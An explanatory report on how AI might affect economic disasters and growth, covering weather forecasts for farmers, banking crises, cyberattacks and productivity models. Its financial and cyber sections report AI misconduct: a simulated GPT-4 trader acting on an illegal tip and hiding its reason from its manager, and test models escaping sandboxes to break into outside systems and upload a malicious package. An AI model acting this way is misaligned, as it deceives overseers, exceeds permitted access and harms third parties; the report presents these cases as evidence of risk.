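However, *An update to ECMWF’s machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) explains that most AI weather models depend on physics-based systems for both their training data and their estimate of current conditions. AI models also don't replace the satellites and weather stations that supply the observations.

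The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs what many researchers consider the best physics-based model. ECMWF put an AI model into daily use in February 2025 and an AI ensemble that July. Haiden and Chevallier, in *Forecast performance 2025*, report that the AI forecasts typically had errors 5 to 15 percent lower than the physics-based ones over the medium range (up to about 15 days). For rain, they gave between half a day and a day of extra notice. ECMWF still runs both kinds of model, partly because the physics-based one works at a finer scale, with a grid spacing of 9 kilometres compared with 31 for the AI model. In May 2026, ECMWF upgraded both and added AI forecasts of waves and snow cover (ECMWF, 2026).

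AI's lead is clearest in predicting where cyclones will go. In the 2025 Atlantic season, Google DeepMind's model slightly beat the US National Hurricane Center's official track forecasts up to three days ahead (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, *Forecast Verification Report*, 2026). By early September 2026, the model's five-day track forecasts for the Atlantic and the Pacific east of the date line were as much as 30 percent better than the official ones (Local 10, *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition*, 2026). But the Center's errors one to three days ahead had fallen by about 75 percent over two decades, mostly before it used AI.

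Predicting a storm's strength is harder. DeepMind's model only matched the official forecasts, and ECMWF's AI model badly underestimated the strongest winds. In August ECMWF introduced a correction that cut the error by two-thirds in its developers' tests on 2025 storms, though it doesn't yet apply to the AI ensemble.

Farmers often need to know about rain weeks or months ahead, and forecasts at that range are much less reliable than shorter-range ones. Haiden and Chevallier found that ECMWF's physics-based forecasts had improved only marginally for the third and fourth weeks, and that its seasonal forecasts had modest skill in 2025. India's AI forecasts of the monsoon's start are a partial exception, because they predict a single event that matters a great deal to farmers.

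### What a good forecast is worth

The best evidence comes from a trial in the Indian state of Telangana. In 2022, Burlig, Jina and colleagues randomly divided 250 villages into three groups (*The value of forecasts*, 2024). Farmers in 100 villages received a forecast of when the monsoon would start, farmers in 50 were offered insurance, and farmers in the other 100 got neither. The forecast came from the Potsdam Institute in Germany about 40 days before the expected rains. It wasn't made with an AI weather model, so the trial measures the value of good forecasts in general.

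The monsoon's start date matters because a late start shortens the growing season. J-PAL's *The Impact of Long-Range Weather Forecasts for Farmers’ in India*, a summary of the trial, reports that a three-week delay reduces rice yields by 2 to 3.4 percent and cotton yields by 5.2 to 8.6 percent. Before the trial, some farmers expected the rains up to four weeks earlier than others did.

The forecast was for an average monsoon, which was good news for farmers who had expected a later start and bad news for those who had expected an earlier one. Farmers who got good news planted 21 percent more land and were 36 percent more likely to grow a cash crop. Those who got bad news planted 22 percent less land, and there was some evidence that more of them ran businesses outside farming. The effects on profits are uncertain because severe floods then hit the area. When flooded farms are excluded, profits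 rose by about $493 among farmers who got good news and fell by about $341 among those who got bad news.

Farmers who got bad news spent less and could earn money elsewhere, so a fall in their farm profits doesn't mean the news harmed them. Food consumption is a better measure of the overall effect. It was 7 percent higher in the forecast villages than in the comparison villages, where people consumed food worth $13.22 each over 30 days. The gain is about 93 cents per person in that time, or $56 for a family of five if it lasted all year.

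The $56 gain comes from a year in which the forecast was right. In tests on the past 50 years, it would have been right about 73 percent of the time. If a family lost as much from a wrong forecast as it gained from a right one, the average benefit would be (0.73 − 0.27) × $56, or about $26 a year. The forecast would do more harm than good only if the loss were more than 2.7 times the gain. Nobody has yet measured that loss in a trial.

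India sent out AI-based forecasts on a far larger scale in 2025. The government told 38 million farmers when to expect the start of the rains, up to four weeks ahead, according to the University of Chicago, whose researchers worked on the programme. The system blended AI weather models with a statistical model of past monsoons. Agri Times reports that between 31 and 52 percent of farmers changed their planting decisions, such as when to sow or which crop to grow. These figures don't show how many would have changed their plans without the forecast, or whether the farmers earned more. In May 2026 India's weather service launched a new system that issues forecasts every Wednesday for more than 3,000 sub-districts in 16 states, according to Business Today (2026).

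If each of the 38 million farmers' families gained the full $56, the total would be about $2.1 billion a year, or 0.05 percent of India's GDP. This is probably too high, since the AI forecasts gave less notice than the one in Telangana and will sometimes be wrong. The trial was also too small to affect cotton prices, but if millions of farmers grew more cotton in the same year, the price would fall and each would gain less. Even at the full amount, the forecasts would raise the level of Indian income slightly without adding to growth in later years. Still, $56 is a large gain for a family that spends $13 per person a month on food, and the message costs very little to send.

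*The Social Value of Hurricane Forecasts* (Molina and Rudik, 2024) covers every hurricane that made landfall in the United States between 2005 and 2022. People spent more on protection when forecasters predicted stronger storms, and damage was greater when forecasts underestimated the storm. Forecast improvements since a national forecasting programme began in 2007 cut total costs by 23 percent, or $2 billion per hurricane, which is more than the annual budget for all federal weather forecasting. With two landfalls a year, the saving is about $4 billion, or a little over 0.01 percent of US GDP.

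Most of these improvements came before AI, but they suggest what AI could add. Google DeepMind's three-day cyclone forecasts are about as accurate as earlier models' two-day forecasts, a gain the company compares to a decade of progress. If this gain reduced the damage by another 23 percent, and the lasting losses that Hsiang and Jina estimate fell by the same proportion, a country that suffers one 7.4 percent loss every 50 years would grow about 0.035 percentage points a year faster. A country with such a loss every decade would gain about 0.18 points, a substantial benefit if the lasting losses are real.

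But warnings protect people better than buildings. Four days before Hurricane Melissa hit Jamaica in October 2025, the US National Hurricane Center predicted its position to within 11 nautical miles, according to NOAA, which runs the Center. The forecasters used DeepMind's model among other sources. The storm still did $8.8 billion in physical damage, or 41 percent of Jamaica's yearly GDP, the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank estimated.

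### Weather outside the historical record

AI models learn from past weather, so they might fail when conditions are more extreme than anything in their training data. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, using the heat, cold and wind records of 2018 and 2020. The AI models did well in ordinary weather, but ECMWF's physics-based model predicted the records better at almost every forecast range. The AI models usually predicted too little heat, and their errors were larger when a place broke its record by more.

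In October 2026 two groups of researchers replied that this comparison was unfair. The AI models in the test each gave a single forecast and had been trained to predict the average of possible outcomes. Suppose tomorrow's high is equally likely to be 36 or 42 degrees, and the local record is 40. The average is 39, so a model that predicts the average won't forecast a record, even though the chance of one is 50 percent. A single run of a physics-based model will show either 36 or 42, so it will sometimes forecast the record.

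Ensembles avoid this problem because they give a probability for each outcome. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compared two AI ensembles with ECMWF's physics-based one for 2022. Three days ahead, the AI ensembles did 21 and 24 percent better on record heat by the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast probability and what happened. They also did better when checked against weather station measurements, but by a smaller margin. About half of the station records were still hotter than every forecast in the AI ensembles, compared with 62 to 63 percent for the physics-based ensemble.

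Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, found that AI's advantage in forecasting heat grew as they looked further beyond the old records. At the most extreme level, much of that advantage came from fewer false alarms, because the physics-based ensemble predicted such heat about eight times as often as it occurred. Heat that extreme occurred only 28 times in their data, however, and in those cases Google's model did 18 percent worse than the physics-based ensemble. Results for wind were mixed.

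The dispute therefore centres on how to weigh missed events against false alarms. Scoring forecasts only on days when a record was broken would favour a model that predicted a record every day. In *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that the physics-based model usually scored better under that kind of scoring, while AI models generally did better when false alarms also counted. Zhongwei Zhang, who led the original critical study, co-wrote the paper.

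The evidence now favours AI ensembles for predicting extreme heat, but it is inconclusive for the disasters that cost most. Wessel and colleagues tested only temperature in a single year, and they say it is still unknown whether AI can predict unprecedented cyclones or rainfall. These studies therefore can't measure the risk a country would take by relying on AI alone for flood warnings.

### Forecasts that fail to help

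In Telangana, fewer than 10 percent of farmers said they got weather information from the government or its farm advisers, and most relied on other farmers. A more accurate model can't help farmers who never receive its forecasts, and farmers who do receive them may lack the money for extra seed or the land to plant it on.

Forecasts that change too often are also hard to use. In September 2026 DeepMind's model had the most accurate track forecasts overall for Hurricane Lowell, near Hawaii, but its predictions swung back and forth before settling on the right path. The National Hurricane Center's forecasters changed theirs more gradually. Local 10 explains that they accept slightly larger errors to keep their forecasts consistent, because officials can't order and cancel an evacuation every six hours.

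A forecast that reaches everyone creates a different danger, because one mistake can affect every farmer at once. Suppose that without a forecast, each farmer has a 40 percent chance of planting at the wrong time and losing a tenth of the crop. If their mistakes are independent, the national harvest is about 4 percent short every year. If they all follow one forecast that is right 73 percent of the time, the average loss falls to 2.7 percent, but the harvest is 10 percent short in about one year in four. With the price response assumed earlier, grain would cost 40 percent more in those years, instead of 16 percent more every year.

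In practice, farmers don't follow forecasts so closely. Those in the Telangana trial moved their expectations only 27 percent closer to the predicted date, which limits both the benefit of a right forecast and the damage from a wrong one. Separate forecasts for each district would also help if their errors were not all in the same direction. Zhang and colleagues found that AI models tended to make mistakes on the same events, possibly because they share training data, so consulting several of them offers limited protection. A physics-based forecast is a more independent check, and grain reserves can limit the price rise when every forecast is wrong.

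## Financial crises and failures of computer systems

When millions of farmers follow one forecast, a single error can damage the whole harvest. Financial firms that rely on the same AI model face a similar but greater danger, because they owe each other money and can all try to sell at once.

### How a bank's losses become lost output

A bank's losses reach the rest of the economy mainly through its lending. A bank with $100 billion in loans might get $92 billion of its funds from depositors and other lenders and $8 billion from shareholders. The shareholders' money is its capital, which absorbs losses. If borrowers fail to repay $4 billion, only $4 billion of capital remains. To bring capital back to 8 percent of its loans without raising new money, the bank has to cut its lending from the remaining $96 billion to $50 billion.

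If many banks cut lending at the same time, healthy companies lose their loans, cancel projects and lay off workers. Banks that sell assets to raise cash push prices down, which causes losses at other banks with the same assets. Depositors may withdraw their money simply because they expect others to, and a bank that could have repaid everyone over time can fail within days.

In Jordà and colleagues' data, the ten-year loss of consumption was 4.7 points larger after a recession with a financial crisis than after an ordinary one. Their figures imply about one financial crisis every 24 years. If the crises caused the whole difference and consumption never made it up, they lowered consumption growth by about 0.2 percentage points a year (4.7 ÷ 24). This partly overlaps with the disaster drag estimated earlier, because both include the Great Depression. If AI prevented one financial crisis in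 ten, it would add at most about 0.02 points a year to consumption growth.

### What AI can do for supervisors

Banks already use machine learning to flag payments that look like fraud. Fraud mostly moves money from victims to criminals, so stopping it helps the victims but usually changes total output very little.

Supervisors could gain more. A supervisor with every bank's data could use AI to search the loan records of hundreds of banks and find, for example, that many of them have lent to the same borrower through different companies. No single bank could see this from its own records.

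Jon Danielsson, an economist at the London School of Economics, doubts that AI will end financial crises. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he argues that the weaknesses behind a crisis build up over years, usually where supervisors aren't looking, and that politicians rarely want to give up growth today to prevent a crisis later. AI also has few crises to learn from. It may perform well for years in calm markets and earn people's trust, then fail in a crisis, when they need it most. If supervisors buy the same models as the banks, they may miss the same risks and take their agreement with the banks as evidence that both are right.

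AI can also help banks hide risk. Regulators use stress tests, which calculate how much a bank would lose in an imagined downturn. Suppose a test assumes that share prices fall by 30 percent but leaves the price of some complex bond unchanged. Software set to maximise profit and pass the test will tend to buy that bond, whether or not it is safe. The bank's reported risk will look low, and it will have broken no rule. If other banks use similar software, many of them will own the same bond when its price falls.

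### Faster runs and similar decisions

*Artificial intelligence and financial crises* (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2024) uses game theory to study what happens when AI manages a bank's cash and short-term borrowing. After a shock, each bank can "run" by selling assets and calling in loans, or stay. Running is the right choice if a crisis is coming, and the first to run gets the best prices. When the investment firm Archegos collapsed in 2021, Goldman Sachs and Deutsche Bank sold early and lost little, while Credit Suisse and Nomura were slower and lost $5.5 billion and $2.87 billion respectively.

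Suppose running costs a bank $3 million because it has to sell at a discount. If it stays, it earns $2 million if the trouble passes but loses $20 million in a crisis. The bank does better by running whenever the chance of a crisis is above 23 percent. If the central bank can lend quickly enough to cut the loss to $8 million, that threshold rises to 50 percent. Central banks designed their emergency lending for crises that unfold over days or weeks. If AI shortens a crisis to hours, help may come too late. In that case, banks will run at the lower threshold, which makes a crisis more likely.

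The danger grows when banks use similar models. Suppose a false rumour gives each of ten banks a 20 percent chance of withdrawing its funds from a borrower. If the banks decide independently, the chance that at least eight withdraw is about 1 in 13,000. If they all use one model and it reacts the same way at each bank, the chance is 1 in 5. Such rumours are also easier to create now. In 1814, a man in uniform arrived in Dover with false news of Napoleon's death, and the price of British government debt rose in London until the hoax was exposed. Today, a fake video of a bank's chief executive could reach traders in seconds.

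In the same model, AI can calm markets after smaller shocks, because a bank that correctly expects the trouble to pass will hold on to its assets or buy more. AI could therefore make small panics rarer and large ones worse, which would hurt long-run growth on balance if large crises cause most of the lasting damage. This is still theory, since no AI-driven banking crisis has yet tested it.

The few experiments on AI traders give mixed results. Danielsson cites a study in which Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn had GPT-4 manage a simulated share portfolio and gave it a tip it could not legally use. The model traded on the tip and hid its reason from its manager. This is evidence that a model under pressure to make money may break rules and conceal it, but the study involved a single trader, so it doesn't show whether many models would sell at once.

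Hansen and Lee (2025) tested herding more directly by having language models repeat laboratory experiments in which each trader receives a private clue about an asset's value and sees what earlier traders did. The models relied more on their own clues and copied others less than people had. However, the models herded when the instructions pushed them to maximise profit, and in a real market their clues might all come from the same data.

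### The investment boom as a source of risk

AI could also cause a crisis without trading, because so much money now depends on its success. Oxford Economics' *US AI Tracker* (2026) estimates that AI spending added 0.4 percentage points to US growth in 2025 and forecasts a similar contribution for 2026. The economy grew by 2.2 percent over 2025, so AI spending accounted for a little under a fifth of that growth.

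The Economic Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, reached a similar figure in early 2026 in *An Overview of the Macroeconomics of AI in the U.S.* It looked at the kinds of investment that AI would be expected to raise, such as data centres, computers and software, and found that these added 0.76 percentage points to growth in the first half of 2025, about 0.35 points more than in an average year between 2007 and 2019. The real contribution is probably smaller, since perhaps a third or more of the equipment is imported, and imports don't count towards US output.

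At that time, companies were paying for most of this investment out of profits. They have since borrowed much more. The Bank of England expects the largest cloud-computing companies, known as hyperscalers, to issue more than $305 billion of bonds in 2026, over twice as much as in 2025, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). The Bank estimates their total debts and commitments at more than $4 trillion. EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026) explains that this total includes leases, guarantees and purchase commitments, so it measures what the companies could have to pay, not what they have lost.

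Much of the borrowing is hard to see. A separate company may borrow to build a data centre, while a hyperscaler signs a long lease on it and guarantees part of the debt. The loan then stays off the hyperscaler's balance sheet, even though the hyperscaler's rent will repay it.

Other deals are circular. For example, a chip maker might invest $10 billion in an AI company that promises to buy $15 billion of its chips. If the AI company fails, the chip maker loses both its investment and its customer. According to *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks* (Vamvakidis and Wu, 2026), the IMF examined 14 such deals made since 2023. They involved about $300 billion in shares and $650 billion in debt, in exchange for $1.4 trillion in promised future revenue.

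### What a fall in share prices would do

The Economic Policy Institute calculated how much a fall in share prices would reduce spending. US shares were trading at about 40 times company earnings. If that ratio fell to 30, a little above its long-run average, prices would fall by a quarter. Households held about $40 trillion in shares, so they would lose $10 trillion. People typically cut their spending by about 2 cents for each dollar of share wealth they lose:

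$10 trillion × 0.02 = $200 billion, or about 0.65 percent of GDP

The same method works for other losses:

| Loss to households | Fall in spending | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| $4 trillion | $80 billion | 0.26% |
| $10 trillion | $200 billion | 0.65% |
| $40 trillion (all their shares) | $800 billion | 2.6% |

The fall in the first row is roughly the size of a recent one. In one week of November 2026, companies in the Nasdaq index lost more than $4 trillion in value, although prices then partly recovered. Even if none of the loss had been recovered, US spending would have fallen by less than $80 billion, because foreigners own many of these shares. If households now hold more than $40 trillion in shares, a 25% fall in share prices would reduce spending more than it would have in early 2026. Each extra $10 trillion of holdings adds $50 billion to the fall in spending.

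More surprisingly, the last row shows that even if every share households own became worthless, the resulting drop in spending would reduce GDP by far less than 10 percent. The crash would have to do damage in other ways to cause a fall that large.

One of these is investment. If companies also stopped building data centres, the combined loss could approach 1 percent of GDP, by the Economic Policy Institute's estimate, which might be enough to cause a recession. The other is debt. When technology shares crashed in 2000–01, shareholders bore most of the losses and the banks stayed sound. In 2008 the losses fell on banks that had lent against houses, and lending collapsed. The Economic Policy Institute saw little sign of fragile debt in AI when it made its estimate, but the borrowing since then makes that finding less reassuring.

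Danielsson argues that the damage depends mainly on who holds the debt. If pension funds and insurers hold it, investors lose money, but if banks hold it, the losses can cut off credit to everyone else. Banks might not cope well. In the IMF's latest stress test, banks with 22 percent of the world's bank assets ended up with less capital than regulators require, up from 18 percent a year earlier. That test covered a general downturn, not an AI crash. The Bank of England judges in its *Financial Stability Report* (2026) that the British financial system has been resilient so far, but that governments with high debts have less capacity to respond to the next shock.

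What the boom had built would survive a crash. Many internet companies failed after 2000, but the internet remained, and cheap data centres could be useful to whoever bought them. If the banks stayed sound, the lasting effect on growth would probably be small.

### Repairing software and breaking into it

AI that can find flaws in software helps whoever uses it first. In the 2025 final of a contest run by DARPA, a US defence research agency, AI systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in widely used software and repaired 43 of them without human help. They also found 18 flaws that were already in the software.

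Models have improved a great deal since then. In August 2026 more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks on hospitals, water systems and other essential services (Axios, *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning*, 2026). In their letter, the companies also argued that AI was already helping defenders fix weaknesses that had built up for years (quoted in Insurance Journal, *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve*, 2026). Several signatories sell AI models or security products, so they benefit if customers take the warning seriously.

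Other evidence also suggests defenders have less time. Vamvakidis and Wu report that in more than 70 percent of reported cases in 2026, software makers had almost no time to fix a flaw before attackers used it. That share has more than doubled since 2021, when makers typically had close to 300 days. The figure doesn't show how much of the change is due to AI, and it leaves out flaws that engineers fixed before attackers used them.

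Danielsson thinks AI favours attackers, because a defender has to protect everything and an attacker needs only one way in. A simple calculation partly supports him. If a program has 100 flaws and an attacker has a 10 percent chance of finding each one, the attacker is almost certain to find at least one. That chance falls to 65 percent if defenders repair 90 of the flaws, and to 10 percent if they repair 99. AI therefore helps defenders a great deal only if it finds nearly all the flaws.

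Organizations also have to install the repairs. A large bank may do so within hours, while a small hospital with old equipment may take months, and each published repair can show attackers what to look for in the meantime. The Bank of England adds that attackers can more easily remove the safeguards from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

### Weaknesses in cryptography

Banks, shops and governments rely on cryptography, the mathematics used to keep data private and verify who sent a message. If attackers could break a widely used method, they could threaten all of its users at once, so cryptography is one of the clearest potential sources of correlated failure.

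On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses had always existed in the underlying mathematics. The companies reported them to the US government and are keeping the details secret.

The companies say the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public. These weaknesses don't affect the US government's post-quantum standards, which are newer methods designed to withstand future quantum computers. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their systems to those standards by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

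The first visible harm was in financial markets. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week in which conflicting warnings unsettled investors before the companies and the government gave a clearer account. A security warning can itself cause financial trouble if people don't know which systems are safe.

In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures. It also described a new attack on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither attack affected any system in use. HAWK is a good example of prevention, because the flaw was found before anyone depended on the method. Replacing a method that the whole internet already uses will take far longer, and the benefit depends on organisations finishing before attackers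 find the same flaw.

### AI agents that entered real systems

In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped a cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI was running the test without the software that normally blocks dangerous cyber activity. No person directed the attack. According to Danielsson, the models were looking for the answers to the test. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that OpenAI later said it could have reacted sooner to prevent the breach.

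In *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses 'most immediate concern'*, Martin (2026) notes that models being tested at Anthropic, Meta and Britain's AI Security Institute also targeted outside systems without permission. Anthropic disclosed four such incidents between July and September. It had told its models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. In one case, a model uploaded a malicious package to a public software library.

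These were real intrusions into other organisations' systems, but none is known to have interrupted payments, hospitals or power supplies. Their cost was far too small to affect GDP. They show that a test meant to make AI safer can cause a breach, and that a model can do harm while pursuing an ordinary goal. Whether people could lose control of AI on a much larger scale is a separate and harder question.

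### How large a cyber failure would have to be

Lloyd's of London, the insurance market, estimated in 2023 that a major cyberattack on a financial payments system could cost the world $3.5 trillion over five years. That is less than 1 percent of what the world produces in that time.

By a rough calculation, a cyberattack that stopped a fifth of a country's economy for a week would fall far short of an economic disaster. It would reduce the year's output by about 0.4 percent, and companies would later make up some of the lost work. To reduce a year's output by 10 percent, the attack would have to stop a fifth of the economy for six months. Engineers can usually restore computers from backups much sooner than that, although damage to physical equipment such as power transformers could take longer to repair.

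A cyberattack could do more harm if it struck during a financial crisis. If an attack had stopped a bank's payments in October 2008, other banks might have assumed that it had run out of money and stopped lending to it. They would be less likely to assume this in calm times. If the attack had also disabled the payments system, emergency loans from the central bank might not have reached the banks that needed them. Danielsson points out that an attacker can wait for such a moment, or try to create one with false rumours. Andrew Bailey, who chairs the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors financial risks, has urged firms to prepare for failures that hit many of them at once.

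Even the financial crisis of 2008–09 was too small for Barro and Jin to count as a world disaster, so a cyberattack would have to make a similar crisis considerably worse for it to qualify.

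## Fewer disasters compared with higher productivity

By preventing pandemics, crop failures and financial crises, AI could plausibly add a few hundredths of a percentage point a year to growth in most countries. Whether that is small depends on how much AI adds by making people more productive. Economists' figures for this productivity effect range from about 0.05 to more than 13 percentage points a year.

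### Counting the tasks AI can do

The lowest well-known estimate comes from *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025). The paper uses a version of Hulten's theorem, in which the rise in total factor productivity (TFP) equals the share of the economy's tasks that a technology affects, times the average cost saving on those tasks.

Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse* that he expects firms to automate about 5 percent of tasks profitably in the near term, and TFP to rise by about 0.55 percent over a decade. Together these figures imply an average saving of 11 percent:

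0.05 × 0.11 = 0.0055

That is 0.055 percentage points a year. He expects GDP to rise more, by 1 to 1.5 percent, or 0.10 to 0.15 points a year if the rise takes a decade.

Both inputs could easily be too low. If AI affected 20 percent of tasks and saved 30 percent on each, the same multiplication would give 6 percent. The economists Aghion and Bunel questioned some of Acemoglu's inputs and estimated about 0.7 points of TFP growth a year, more than ten times his figure. Acemoglu is cautious because most studies of AI at work cover easy, well-defined tasks, which are not typical of the economy. He accepts that something close to AGI could bring huge gains, but he doubts it is near.

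### Weak links

Hulten's theorem works best for small changes. If AI could do some tasks almost for free, growth would depend mainly on the tasks it couldn't do. A restaurant whose robot cooks a thousand meals an hour can still serve only as many people as its waiters can handle.

Jones and Tonetti (2026) build a model around such weak links in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* Its key number is the elasticity of substitution, η, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. When η is below 1, every task is essential. If machines become infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share s of GDP, and nothing else changes, output is multiplied by

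(1/(1 − s))^(η/(1 − η))

Jones and Tonetti set η, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, at 0.3. At that value, unlimited free software would make the US less than 1 percent richer, because software is about 2 percent of its GDP. If AI did a third of the economy's work, roughly the share of cognitive labour, at no cost, GDP would rise by only about 19 percent. The gain would be 50 percent with an η of 0.5, and GDP would more than triple with an η of 0.75.

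Over time, machines take over more tasks. In the model, a firm switches to a machine when the machine becomes as cheap as a worker, so the switch itself saves nothing. The gain comes afterwards, because machines improve faster than people, by at least 3 percentage points a year in the US industries that Jones and Tonetti studied. Higher output also pays for more research, which improves the machines and leads to more automation.

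If AI continues the historical pattern, this feedback is slow. Income is about 3 percent above its old trend in 2040 and 13 percent above it in 2060, and growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. The extra growth averages 0.15 percentage points a year from 2020 to 2040 and 0.31 percentage points a year from 2020 to 2060.

In their fastest scenario, machines in every industry improve as quickly as those in the computer industry have. Growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless people must always do some essential tasks. No real economy could have infinite income, so some limit outside the model would prevent this. In a later version in Jones's *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), growth reaches 13 percent by 2040.

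The two scenarios differ so much because of the automation rate, which is how fast the share of tasks still done by people shrinks. Jones and Tonetti approximate the strength of the feedback as

(0.5 + 1.43 × automation rate) / 3

Here 0.5 is the yearly percentage improvement in people's work on a given task, 3 is the growth rate of total output, and 1.43 comes from η. At the historical automation rate of 1.7 percent a year, the result is just under 1, and growth rises gradually. At the computer industry's rate of 4 percent, it is about 2, and growth explodes.

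The automation rate is also the hardest input to measure. Jones and Tonetti estimated it by asking ChatGPT to list the tasks in each industry and judge how far firms had automated each one by various dates, a step they call heroic. For private business as a whole, halving that rate reduced their minimum estimate of how much faster machines improve than people from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

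Coey (2026) objects in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* that new ideas in the model help every task in a fixed pattern, whereas real companies would aim their research at the bottlenecks. The model also leaves out self-improving AI and digital workers. The blog Bayesian Investor (2026) argues in *Weak links and limits to economic growth* that robots will match people at general labour by about 2030, and expects growth of at least 30 percent by 2040. If either critic is right, the historical automation rate is a poor guide to the future.

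The strongest evidence against a productivity-driven rise in growth is that earlier inventions never raised the long-run growth rate. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) points out that US income per person has grown by about 2 percent a year since 1870, a period that included electrification and a roughly 100-million-fold increase in the computing power on a typical desk.

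### What forecasters expect

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters (people with a record of very accurate forecasts) and 401 members of the public for *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. The median forecast in each group was that US GDP would grow about 2.5 percent a year. Government agencies and private forecasters typically expect 2.0 percent in the medium run and 1.7 percent in the long run.

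The gap of 0.5 to 0.8 points can't be attributed to AI alone, because the forecasts also reflect ageing, immigration and everything else respondents had in mind. Their TFP forecasts exclude some of these influences. The economists expected TFP to grow by 1.2 percent a year in the late 2020s and 1.5 percent in the late 2040s, about 0.4 points above the Congressional Budget Office's forecast for each period.

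The survey also included a scenario in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. The economists gave this a 14 percent chance. If it happened, they expected growth of 3.3 percent a year in 2025–29 and 3.5 percent in 2045–49. For the later period, superforecasters expected 4.0 percent and AI experts 5.3 percent, so the study's abstract gives a figure of around 4 percent for experts in general. Respondents' long-run forecasts differed mainly because they disagreed about how very capable AI would affect the economy, and less because they disagreed about how soon it would arrive.

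The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of the study, lists the economists' reasons for expecting modest growth, including slow adoption, trade wars, an ageing population and shortages of chips and power. Some also mentioned war and social collapse, but these probably had little effect on the median forecasts. A country with a 2.4 percent yearly chance of entering an economic disaster has about an 11 percent chance of entering one within five years, so the median forecast describes a period without one. Comparing these forecasts with the gains from prevention therefore involves little double counting.

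Company executives are more optimistic than economists. Princeton (2026) summarises a survey of 6,000 executives by Nick Bloom and co-authors. About 70 percent of firms used AI, but it had done little for productivity in the previous three years. The executives still expected it to double productivity growth over the next three.

Productivity growth may already be speeding up. In an August paper published by EIG (2026), a Washington research group, the economist Chad Syverson calculates that a lasting rise in US productivity growth from 1.5 to 2.2 percent a year would make GDP per person 7 percent higher after a decade. He thinks AI may have begun to contribute, though something else could have started the acceleration.

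### The case for explosive growth

Growth is limited today partly because people can build more machines but can't quickly produce more workers or scientists. If AI and robots could do every job, including research, a richer economy could build more AI and robots. These would produce more ideas and output, which would let the economy build still more of them, and the growth rate would keep rising.

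Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, projects growth of 10 to 20 percent a year, according to Princeton. Philip Trammell, Anton Korinek, Tom Davidson and the research group Epoch AI have argued that explosive growth is possible. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu put the odds of explosive growth by 2100 at roughly 50 percent if AI can broadly replace human labour. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a newer model by Davidson and co-authors, in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances quickly enough.

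The argument depends on how many tasks remain for people. In Jones and Tonetti's model, if people must always do 5 percent of tasks, unlimited automation of the rest multiplies output by about 3.6. Growth then slows to the rate at which people get better at the remaining work. Land, energy and regulation could also limit growth, even if no human task did.

Korinek and Jones, who have stressed opposite sides of this debate, worked with colleagues on *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (2026), which Anthropic's research institute published in September. The paper describes three possible paths to 2030 without saying how likely each one is. In the modest scenario, AI affects 4 percent of the economy's tasks and growth in 2030 is 2.4 percent, compared with 2.0 percent without AI. In the substantial scenario, AI affects 12 percent of tasks and growth is 5.4 percent. In the extreme scenario,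 AI affects 30 percent of tasks and growth is 15.4 percent. The model leaves out catastrophic risks and business cycles, so it covers only the productivity side of the comparison.

### The two effects side by side

Disasters lowered growth by an estimated 0.28 to 0.42 percentage points a year between 1890 and 2006. If AI prevented a tenth of that loss, growth would rise by 0.03 to 0.04 points a year. Preventing a quarter would add 0.07 to 0.10 points, and preventing half would add 0.14 to 0.21.

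The table shows each of these gains as a percentage of what AI might add through productivity. The percentages are this report's own calculations, using the middle of each range. Extra growth is in percentage points a year, compared with growth without AI. For the economists' forecasts, the comparison is with the official and private baselines instead.

| Productivity estimate | Extra growth | A tenth of the drag removed | A quarter removed | Half removed |
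|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, TFP | 0.055 | 60% | 160% | 320% |
| Acemoglu, GDP | 0.10–0.15 | 28% | 70% | 140% |
| Jones and Tonetti, historical pattern to 2040 | 0.15 | 23% | 58% | 117% |
| Jones and Tonetti, historical pattern to 2060 | 0.31 | 11% | 28% | 56% |
| Korinek and colleagues, modest | 0.4 | 9% | 22% | 44% |
| Karger and colleagues, economists' forecast | 0.5–0.8 | 5% | 13% | 27% |
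| EIG, lasting acceleration | 0.7 | 5% | 13% | 25% |
| Karger and colleagues, economists, rapid progress | 1.3–1.8 | 2% | 6% | 11% |
| Korinek and colleagues, substantial | 3.4 | 1% | 3% | 5% |
| Jones and Tonetti, fastest, 2030–40 | 4–8 | 1% | 1% | 3% |
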